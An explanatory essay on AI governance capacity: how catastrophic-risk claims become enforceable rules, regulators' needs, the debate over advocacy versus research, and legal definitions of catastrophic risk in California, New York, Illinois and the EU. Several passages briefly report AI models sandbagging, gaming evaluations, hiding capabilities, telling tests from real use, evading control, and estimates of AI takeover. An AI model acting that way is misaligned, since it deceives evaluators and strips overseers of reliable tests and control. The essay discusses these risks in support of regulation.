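# Governance capacity in AI safety: turning catastrophic risk into workable policy

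## What governance capacity is and how a risk becomes a rule

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of that work is technical, and some depends on governments. Governance capacity is the ability of public institutions, and of organizations working with them, to understand AI, make rules for it and get those rules followed.

The idea of governance capacity is older than AI policy. In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) defined governance as a government's ability "to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services". He deliberately left democracy and the government's goals out of the definition, so a government that pursues a bad aim competently still governs well by his measure. *Rethinking Governance Capacity As Organizational and Systemic Resources* defines governance capacity as the resources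 an institution needs to make sound policy choices and carry them out.

### The parts of capacity

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists the resources to check for in each body responsible for AI: a clear mandate, suitable authority, staff, expertise, stable funding, independence and a way to coordinate with other bodies. Access to information is not a separate item on the list, but for AI it should be.

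Expertise means knowing enough to tell a good safety test from a poor one. Fukuyama divides capacity into two halves, resources and the professional training of officials. He partly credits training for the improvement of central banks in developing countries between the debt crises of the 1980s and the early 2000s. Money pays for experts and the computing power they need, and the funding has to continue after the strategy launches.

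Access to information is a problem because the developer holds most of it, including what data it used, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders often have none of this information, sometimes for defensible reasons such as protecting trade secrets and security. Legal authority is the power to demand the information anyway, order changes and punish refusal.

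Independence is the only part of governance capacity that an agency can have too much of. Fukuyama draws the relation between a bureaucracy's autonomy and its performance as an upside-down U. With too little autonomy, politicians fill the agency with their own appointees or constrain it with detailed instructions. With too much, the agency sets its own goals, as the military services of Imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy. The best amount depends on competence, since a skilled agency can use discretion well and a weak one needs tighter rules. An AI regulator needs independence from the companies it examines as well as from ministers.

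Governance capacity also requires working procedures that set who reviews the developer's report, how long they have, and which agency acts when two could claim responsibility. Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022), in *Common regulatory capacity for AI*, studied whether British regulators saw a need for shared arrangements to coordinate, exchange knowledge and pool resources.

Having more of one part of governance capacity does not make up for lacking another. For example, an agency can hire excellent biologists and still have no right to see the model.

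### Models, tests and the bodies that run them

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Because the most capable models keep changing, laws usually identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A developer can estimate training compute before anyone knows what the model can do. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now make models more capable by letting them use more computing power while they answer, which training compute doesn't include.

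A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Most frameworks take an if-then form: if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company adds stated safeguards or holds the model back. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

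Three public bodies recur in this field. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British government's science and technology department, tests frontier models and informs policymakers. The US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Secretary re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses it. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, and its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main contact point in government for testing, which it arranges through voluntary agreements. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three that enforces a law against developers,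 namely the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request information, evaluate models and order corrections, according to *National Governance*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook.

### Following one claim

Companies already act on a version of the claim that a model could help an unskilled person cause a mass-casualty attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a risk is a good deal weaker than finding one, but it was enough for the companies to take precautions.

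The claim is clear as a warning but useless as a rule, because no official could tell whether a company had obeyed it. Prabhakar and colleagues had the same difficulty scoring national policies. "Model misuse" was too broad to score, so they replaced it with questions they could answer by reading the policy, such as what testing it requires, who is responsible for it and whether anyone must report incidents. The attack claim needs to be replaced with similarly specific questions.

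**Which harm counts?** "Mass-casualty" needs a numerical threshold, which differs from law to law. "Help" is harder to define. A model that repeats what is in a library book helps in a sense, but banning it would change very little. Risk analysts therefore speak of marginal risk, which is how much releasing a model raises the danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. "Unskilled" also needs a baseline, perhaps a person with a search engine but no training in the relevant science.

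A rule has to specify which developers it covers. A duty on everyone who trains a model would include students, while a list of named companies would be out of date within a year or two. The usual compromise is to define coverage by training compute, though a law can add other criteria. The European Commission, for example, may also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users. The rule also has to address firms that build products on someone else's model and people who modify a model after downloading it, including whether the original developer is still responsible if one of them removes the safeguards.

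**How much risk is too much?** No test can show that the risk is zero. A risk threshold sets the likelihood and severity above which a risk is unacceptable, such as a given yearly chance of a given number of deaths. A capability threshold sets the level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or stops a release, such as novices doing markedly better with the model than without it on a harmless stand-in task. Companies mostly use capability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues observe that safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit quantitative risk threshold. One likely reason is that developers can already test for ability, but nobody has a long enough record of AI-assisted attacks to calculate a probability.

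**What must the developer do?** The developer might have to test the model before release, restrict who can use it, guard it against theft or keep it off the market. Each of these requirements needs more detail than a statute usually gives. The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable models, and *National Governance* lists what that phrase leaves open: what level is adequate, what counts as part of the model and its physical infrastructure, and what evidence would show that both are secure. A separate, voluntary Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. A vague word like "adequate" also gives discretion to whoever applies it. If Fukuyama is right about discretion, that is a reasonable risk only if the agency is strong.

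The checker can be the developer, a government body or a private auditor. For outside checkers, *National Governance* sets out six conditions: access, a searching attitude, scrutiny in proportion to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. Someone repeating the novice test, for example, would need the model, people able to recognise a dangerous answer, and no reason to fear the developer's displeasure. A bad result also has to lead to action, so Prabhakar and colleagues ask whether it obliges anyone to fix the problem.

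Someone must be able to detect a breach before a rule can be enforced. Detected breaches can then lead to orders to correct them, fines, and perhaps withdrawal of the model, and the company can appeal.

With all six answered, the claim becomes a rule that might read as follows. A developer that trains a model with more than X operations must test, by method M and before release, whether the model gives novices more than Y additional help towards an attack that would kill more than Z people. If it does, the developer must apply safeguards S. Agency A may repeat the test, and may fine a developer that skipped it or ignored the result. Somebody has to replace each of the six letters with a defensible value, and do so again when the technology changes.

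### Where the claim stalls

If a rule defines the harm vaguely, a company can choose an easy test, pass it and truthfully report that it found nothing. Better drafting can only partly fix this, because some of the vagueness comes from limits in the science. Bengio and colleagues describe benchmarks that don't measure the ability they claim to, often because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. For some weapons-related abilities, a realistic test would itself involve dangerous work. Models can also perform worse in tests than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Legislators therefore face the evidence dilemma. Relying on current tests may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for better tests may leave the public exposed.

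A precise claim about a risk can also fail to become a rule because no one has the power to require anything of developers. CAISI's voluntary agreements let American officials examine models only from developers that agree to them. Powers may also belong to the wrong branch of government. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which examines AI governance in North Carolina, found that the state's executive could set up inventories of AI systems and oversight teams on its own, but public enforcement and a right for individuals to sue needed the legislature. The wording of a rule's trigger also matters, because leading companies have internal models more capable than their public ones. A duty that begins at release does not cover these stronger models until the company decides to sell them.

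Even if the agency has the power, it may be unable to tell whether a developer's long technical report is right to conclude that its model gives novices no meaningful help. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes systems that are technically transparent but still incomprehensible to the regulator overseeing them: "Compliance is satisfied; governing capacity is not." *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains this gap using Collins and Evans's distinction between interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a credible conversation with specialists, and contributory expertise, which is enough to do their work. The paper argues that AI governance today relies on interactional expertise, which becomes inadequate as systems grow more opaque.

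The paper goes further and argues that once a model can game its evaluations and conceal its capabilities, forcing the company to disclose more achieves little, because the company may not know what the model can do either. This claim is argued, not measured, and it applies most strongly to the most opaque systems. An agency with its own biologists and its own access to the model could still rerun the novice test and learn a good deal. But Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes both the company's original test and the agency's rerun less reliable.

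### Having a law and applying it

A rule can meet all of these points on paper and still be poorly enforced. New York City's Local Law 144 is an example from outside frontier AI. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how, since July 2023, the law has required employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to audit them for unequal effects by race and gender. The harm is familiar, the covered parties are identifiable and the duty is fairly concrete. Yet in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city department in charge and judged its enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), lists faulty complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. This is only one department in one city, but the audits it had to police were far simpler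 than testing whether an AI model can help with weapons.

North Carolina's experience suggests why this happens. *Between Niti and Nyaya* found that an inventory of AI systems fit within an existing office and its reporting routine, whereas a complaint process with real authority needed new staff and legal standing. One person interviewed for the study said that some commitments "would require too much effort and human capacity" from those meant to fulfil them. Governments are likely to do first what their existing offices can handle. Doubts about capacity arose early in California, where public comments recorded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) questioned whether the state had the technical expertise to regulate AI at all.

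A recent comparison of countries' readiness to govern frontier AI supports the same conclusion. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. For each indicator, it counted the countries that had "relatively stable arrangements".

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
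| Setting and updating standards | about two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | more than half |
| Independent verification and compliance review | more than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety auditing | fewer than 40% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | around a quarter |
| Risk mitigation and control over deployment | about a fifth |

Rules are more common than the means of applying them. The figure for independent verification is higher than that pattern would suggest, but it may overstate how much verification takes place. The World Internet Conference worked from published documents, so a country can score for announcing a verification scheme that has not yet found a violation, while a country that tests models in secret gets no credit. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which judges what a policy provides on paper and does not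 estimate enforcement. To learn whether a rule works, someone has to examine the agency's files, as the Comptroller's auditors did in New York. Their findings came out almost two and a half years after the law took effect.

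## Why AI safety needs governance work, and what is in shortest supply

Building an agency that can check an AI developer's work takes years and a lot of money, which is only worthwhile if engineers can't make AI safe on their own. The usual argument that they can't starts from incentives. Safety takes money and time, most of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it, and a competitor that skips it gets ahead, so companies leave known safety methods unused.

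Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, made a version of this case in an essay for Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, made another in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, arguing that safety is not a purely technical problem.

### Why companies do too little

Krueger's example of what a company gives up for safety is keeping a human in the loop, which means a person reviews what an AI system proposes before anything happens. A research team may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do about it, while a system that feeds its own output back in as its next instruction needs milliseconds. As AI gets faster, a company gives up more each time it waits for its staff to decide.

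One reply is that safety often pays for itself. A chatbot that follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell, and some researchers call this a negative "alignment tax", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Krueger answers that this leaves out the cost of assurance, or finding out whether a system is safe. He has a point, because customers notice when a model gives a bad answer but can't tell whether the company spent months looking for a rare and terrible failure, so they won't pay extra for the search.

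Krueger also calls safety from human extinction a common good, because everyone benefits from it, whoever provides it. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that means 8,000 expected deaths, and the owner's own death is a tiny part of that total. Krueger adds that if such systems existed we would probably all die very quickly, but this doesn't follow from his numbers. A thousand such systems would carry a combined risk of about 0.1%, and it would take almost 700,000 to reach a 50% chance of extinction. His point about incentives still holds, because an owner who ignores other people's deaths would also be tempted by much riskier systems.

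Lawsuits and bad publicity make companies bear some of the harm they cause. Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and grades companies on safety. According to Fortune (2025), he said four of the five American companies the institute grades now answer its survey, and Google had become more open about its whistleblower policy. Reputation evidently has some effect, at least on what outsiders can see. Tegmark still thinks even well-meaning companies have an incentive to rush products out before a competitor does.

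Dafoe makes the same point about developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race, and extends it beyond safety to any value that slows a competitor down, such as privacy.

A race doesn't fully determine what each company does, though. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, based on what each had disclosed. OpenAI scored 83.3%, against an average of 54%. The gap is wide enough that managers must have some freedom to choose.

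Still, competitors can lower each other's safety standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that several companies measure the risk of their own models relative to what competitors have done. Under such a policy, when one company lowers its standard, others have a reason to lower theirs. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* are consistent with this kind of decline. Among the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four received lower grades and one received a higher grade. The best overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

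### Why solving alignment would not be enough

AI could still be dangerous even if engineers solved alignment completely. Krueger asks his audience to imagine everybody waking up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. Existing laws and norms would probably fail, because people would exploit flaws that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. An AI that faithfully served every user might have a similar effect. If it served only its developer, one company would hold an extreme amount of power. Nuclear weapons already do what their operators want, and the remaining danger comes from how the operators might use them.

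Some harms arise without any one person or group being clearly at fault. Dafoe calls these structural risks and compares them with the effects of the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, new kinds of warfare and climate change. Better engineering inside one laboratory does little about a harm that comes from everyone using a technology at once.

Partly solving alignment may even be worse for a while than failing to solve it, a problem Krueger calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful while still being untrustworthy, and the temptation to deploy it grows faster than the reasons to trust it. If he is right, someone needs the authority to delay deployment even as alignment improves.

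Other researchers expect the institutional problem to be temporary. They argue that if people could reliably control an AI much more capable than themselves, it could help solve the coordination problems that today's governments can't. That may be true, but companies have to build the system first, while they are still racing each other, and the argument assumes that people could control it, which is uncertain.

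### Known methods that go unused

The claim that companies ignore measures they already know about is the easiest part of the case to check. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 0% for something the framework never mentions to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated that a hypothetical company matching the highest score any developer achieved on each criterion would score 54%.

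Subtracting those combined scores from 100% gives a rough idea of how much no company has committed to.

| Part of risk management | Median company | Best of all companies combined | Remainder that no company offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who audits) | 20% | 75% | 25 points |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% | 46 points |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% | 53 points |
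| Analysis and evaluation (thresholds, tolerances) | 17% | 39% | 61 points |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 46 points |

The gap between the median company and one that combined every framework's commitments isn't due to ignorance, because at least one company has already made each commitment. The gap is widest in governance. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although appointing one doesn't require new scientific research.

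The remainder is harder to interpret. Part of it probably requires science that nobody has yet, especially in risk analysis, and part is reluctance that all the companies share. Every framework scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company will accept, which a company could at least describe in words. The scores therefore support the charge of neglect, but they also suggest that a lot of research is still needed.

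The scores also rate companies' documents, which may not match what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the safety report that accompanies a model, despite having promised to share evaluation results. A careful company that publishes little would score badly. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers call them aspirational. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed. Nobody has shown how much a rise from 18% to 54% would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

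### The argument that political will is scarcest

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, concludes that if companies won't adopt these measures themselves, somebody has to make them. Political will here means what the people who set, enforce and explain policy believe about the danger, and how far they are prepared to act on it. The post estimates that roughly 100 to 1,000 of these people matter most, and argues that most of them have never had a serious conversation about AI catastrophe.

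The author estimates that at least a third of the policymakers they have met in international forums fall below the lowest level on a scale of awareness. By the post's count, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI. That number had been doubling every five or six months, which suggests that political will is low but growing. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

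The post's most striking statistic depends on wording. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI for exact strings and found the word "takeover" in only one. Fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned risks to human existence, but about 7% raised some concern about losing control of AI. An official can want a sensible rule on loss of control without using the word "takeover".

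The author acknowledges a stake, calling it "either a conflict of interest or two years of data". CeSIA does the kind of work the author wants funders to support. That is a good reason to check the figures, but not to dismiss the argument.

### Where the figures come from

In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws, estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The director sorted people by the job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, and counted a "policy analyst" as a researcher.

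The count left out government employees, most professors and CAIP's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs for lack of funding. Adding all ten as advocates would bring the ratio to about 3.1 researchers per advocate. The director also tried counting the time researchers spend talking to officials as advocacy, which brought the ratio to just under 3. Researchers still far outnumber advocates after either change, but outsiders can't easily check the count because the list of names is private. The CeSIA post's summary also applies the ratio to "US AI safety", although the count covered only governance and not technical alignment.

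The figure of roughly 500 people comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and covers only non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, worldwide. The same analysis puts technical safety research at about 600 people, for a total of 1,100. Another version gives 489 people at 45 organisations, which is the count CeSIA appears to have used. The numbers for each organisation are what the author called intuitive guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader noticed that each update also raised the numbers for past years, and estimated from this that the true current figures might be 50% to 100% higher, which would still leave the field small.

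CeSIA's head compares AI safety with climate policy, where the UN climate convention has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers. Krueger's comparison is gloomier, because he points out that scientists have agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years and governments are still struggling to act. A large field of advocates may be necessary, but it hasn't been enough in climate policy.

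Anthropic received the best company score, 35%, in a SaferAI rating from July 2025, which the author dated to 2024 in a later comment. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes the same 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used. They revised Anthropic's score to 34% in their December paper. The score for a hypothetical company that copies everyone's best commitments fell from 59% in the post to 54% in the paper.

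The sources support all three figures reasonably well. The figures show a small field with more researchers than advocates, and companies that promise less than they could. The post's argument depends on one more advocate achieving more than one more researcher, which they don't show.

### How much political will might buy

The post uses estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. He estimated the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, under several assumptions about how hard the world tries to prevent it. In Plan D, which is close to the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to get safety measures adopted. In Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow AI development. His original estimate was about 45% under Plan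 D and 7% under Plan A, a relative reduction of 84%.

Greenblatt later said he expected a significantly smaller reduction. His newer figure for Plan A is about 19%, which makes the reduction 58%. He uses the definitions in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this scenario but does not claim it will happen. Greenblatt adds that much depends on how well governments carry out the plan.

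These numbers are one informed person's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. His estimate of the remaining risk under Plan A nearly tripled when he reconsidered it, though the direction stayed the same.

Even taken at face value, the estimates compare whole worlds. A world where Washington and Beijing sign a strict treaty has probably changed in other ways, perhaps through a frightening accident or better relations between the two governments, and those changes may explain some of the lower risk. The estimates are therefore very weak evidence of how much an extra campaigner would reduce risk in a world that stays near Plan D. Part of the benefit in Plan A also comes from giving technical researchers more time, so the estimates can't count as evidence for advocacy over research.

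A slowdown could also go wrong. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses the possibility that the slowdown agreement collapses after years of restraint and sets off a much faster race than the one it prevented. Takeover risk might then be higher than without an agreement. The post expresses doubt that speed is such a large cause of danger, and suggests that how much people know about alignment by then matters too.

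Guesses like Greenblatt's help show where people disagree. For someone who puts the risk of takeover at 45%, his revised Plan A lowers it by 26 percentage points. Someone who starts from 2% would get a reduction of about one point from the same proportional cut, and may reasonably decide that a treaty isn't worth it. CeSIA's head says that this is the main disagreement with Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who prefers light regulation and worries that early rules lock in mistakes.

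### The rival answers

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, plans for the same shortage of political will. In *Ten people on the inside*, he describes a company that pays lip service to AI risk while about ten employees take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. He thinks that if powerful AI comes soon, the world may well have no more political will than this, so technical researchers should prepare measures that those ten people could carry out.

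Shlegeris and the head of CeSIA agree more than they seem to. The CeSIA post quotes Shlegeris as saying that a list of about 40 measures, none of which seem that hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but that he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite to implement. They differ on whether anyone can change that appetite quickly enough. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that superintelligence is probably only a few years away. On that schedule, any campaign or research programme that needs a decade would be too late.

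CAIP called for more advocacy built around specific bills. Its director compared the people who persuade legislators to carpenters and researchers to surveyors. One surveyor is well worth having among a thousand carpenters, but a site with five surveyors and one carpenter will have well-planned plots and almost no houses. CAIP thought that much governance research was several steps removed from any law. It drafted model legislation that included an office to keep technical thresholds up to date. It estimated that its policies would cost industry about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of the industry's 2025 revenue.

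The comparison is valid only if researchers produce nothing but papers. Dafoe thinks that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from researchers becoming more competent, gaining credibility, training newcomers and getting to know the people who will make decisions. On this view, a researcher who has published little of direct use may still be the person a minister calls in a crisis. The 80% is another guess, and CAIP's director would answer that many of these researchers rarely speak to officials.

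*Position* (2024), a paper on the technical side of AI governance, calls for research aimed at making current regulatory proposals work, and raises the concern that some policies create barriers that only large companies can afford to clear. It also calls for closer collaboration between technical researchers and policymakers. Dafoe similarly says the field should be a metropolis with many connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, not an isolated island.

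Almost everyone in this dispute recommends more of what they already do. CeSIA and CAIP are advocacy organisations, Redwood does technical research, and Dafoe wrote as a governance researcher. Each may have gone into the work they thought most useful, but none has measured how useful the alternatives are.

### Whether advocacy could backfire

Advocacy may do harm as well as waste effort, and the CeSIA post takes several worries about harm seriously. One, which it attributes to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can push people towards racing to build AI. On this account, fear of AI helped to inspire new AI companies, including OpenAI. The author accepts part of this but replies that campaigners now have clear requests, such as support for enforcing the EU's Code of Practice.

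Campaigning could also turn AI safety into a partisan cause. The post replies that AI policy is already partisan, but this is a weak answer because campaigning could make it more so. Officials may also stop inviting people they see as campaigners. The post gives a personal account of this concern, and describes how about ten organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, for fear of putting readers off. CeSIA declined to sign it. Such caution preserves access to officials but leaves them no better informed.

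Persuasion is also slow. The post cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, about the most effective method known, shifted people's attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. The post treats this as a reason to repeat the message many times, but it could equally be a reason to expect little from each meeting. Still, a campaign aimed at a few hundred officials can feasibly repeat its message, and small efforts sometimes get results. In Canada, one person working for the campaign group ControlAI assembled a cross-party group of MPs and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, though hearings are still some way from a law.

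Events may do more to raise political awareness of AI risk than either advocates or researchers. The author concedes that Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments, may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than all the civil society groups combined. Yet officials in the author's meetings were concerned only about cyber attacks, and some asked whether the whole thing was hype. A shock seems to help most when officials already understand the risk and have a proposal ready.

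### Whether one input can replace another

Dafoe says that safety research and governance can sometimes substitute for each other. If governments make the AI race less intense, developers have more time and need less exceptional engineering, and if alignment turns out to be easy, racing is less dangerous. They can also complement each other. For example, better technical methods for verifying what a rival is doing could make an international agreement possible.

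For a particular rule, research and advocacy are more often complements. CAIP's director described the value of governance work as something like Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them, so the value is zero if either is zero. If each grew in proportion to the number of people working on it, the 258 people in CAIP's count would achieve most with half doing research and half doing advocacy. That split would raise the product by almost 50% over the present one. CeSIA's head suggests one advocate per researcher, or perhaps three. By the same formula, three advocates per researcher would be only about a tenth better than today's ratio.

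The formula is a simplification. Good research stays useful for years, while advocates have to start again after each election, which is a reason to hire more advocates. But Q can be negative. If a bill would do harm, stronger advocacy makes that harm more likely, and only research will reveal the mistake beforehand.

The public discussion of *AI 2040* included an argument of this kind. One reader objected that controls on large data centres would fail if researchers could still publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Others answered that the plan does try to slow progress in algorithms, and one co-author warned that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If political will for a slowdown appeared tomorrow, governments would quickly need a good answer on whether to restrict the publication of such research.

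Even Q × P leaves out the agency that has to apply the rule, which is where New York's hiring law fell short.

The scarcest input therefore depends on how far each government has got. In Washington, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have introduced a bill that would require developers to test frontier models for loss of control before release, with penalties for those that don't comply. The bill most obviously lacks votes. The European Union already has its law, and the AI Office has to judge whether companies' accounts of their own risks are any good. CeSIA's head thinks political will is the bottleneck, but still lists better ways to model those risks among the research most worth doing. CeSIA is also helping the AI Office develop tests for harmful manipulation.

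## Defining catastrophe and covered developers in law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws about the most serious risks from frontier models. Each law defines the harm it covers and sets a test for which developers it applies to, and developers' duties depend on these definitions. In California, for example, developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, so they can leave out any danger outside the definition.

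### California's definition, clause by clause

California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a large enough harm. The harm is large enough if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if damaged and lost property comes to over $1 billion. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

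- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Fifty-one serious injuries are enough even if nobody dies, though the Act doesn't define "serious". It also doesn't add casualties to property damage, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would fall below both limits. Property can be intangible, so it probably includes data and software. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count, which is sensible because a fairly ordinary hack can reduce a large company's market value by a billion dollars.

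"Foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have expected, and "material" excludes trivial ones. The definition sets a minimum severity for the harm but no minimum probability, so if a developer put the chance of disaster at one in 10,000 and called that immaterial, a court would have to decide whether the developer was right. The definition covers a risk even if nobody has been hurt yet.

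A model can "materially contribute" to harm without being the only cause. Someone who releases a pathogen also needs a laboratory and ingredients, but the model's advice still qualifies as a material contribution if it made a real difference. The Act separately excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

The "single incident" requirement clearly excludes structural harms that accumulate gradually, such as the effects of everyone using a technology at once. But if a model ran a fraud that took $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, for a total of $2 billion, lawyers could argue about whether that was one incident or 200,000.

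In the weapons clause, "expert-level" describes the help, not the person receiving it. The claim that a model could help an unskilled person cause a mass-casualty attack fits the clause well if the model gives the kind of help an expert would. Advice at the level of a good undergraduate might not qualify, even if it was all the attacker needed. The clause does not list help with conventional explosives.

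The clause on crime leaves a bigger gap because it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It would seem to exclude an attack in which a gang directed a model step by step to shut down a hospital network, even if patients died and the gang could never have managed the attack without the model. It would probably cover an attack by a hacker who gave the model a goal and left it to run unsupervised. The model might be equally useful to both, so coverage depends more on how autonomously the model acts than on how dangerous it is. The clause does keep developers from having to plan for every crime in which somebody used their software.

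A model's evasion of its developer's control can qualify without a weapon or crime, but it must still risk harm on the same scale. A model that evaded control and did nothing else would not have caused a catastrophe, though the developer would still have to consider what it might do next.

SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The Act defines a foundation model as a general model that has learned from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The exclusion is a version of marginal risk, where the baseline is what people can already find on the internet or in a library. Other foundation models are not part of that baseline, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's gives the same answer. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a usable plan that a model assembles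 from scattered public facts, since the plan itself may not be available anywhere in a similar form.

Another exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators added this exclusion, along with those for public information and share values, to address opponents' concerns. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

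### The other states and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment brought the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). New York and Illinois both define catastrophic risk in almost exactly California's words.

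Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in these states as well as everywhere else. Capitol News Illinois reported that the three states have about 20% of the US population but, by their lawmakers' estimate, about 40% of the country's AI market. That market share gives developers a strong incentive to comply, but any gap in California's definition is now in three laws.

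The EU instead uses the concept of "systemic risk", which *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

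*Recital 110*, an explanatory note in the Act, gives examples of systemic risk. Like California's definition of catastrophic risk, they include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but they also include harm to democratic processes, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. A model that spread false election news across a continent could therefore pose a systemic risk under European law without posing a catastrophic risk under California's.

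| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same | Significant impact on the EU market, with no fixed number |
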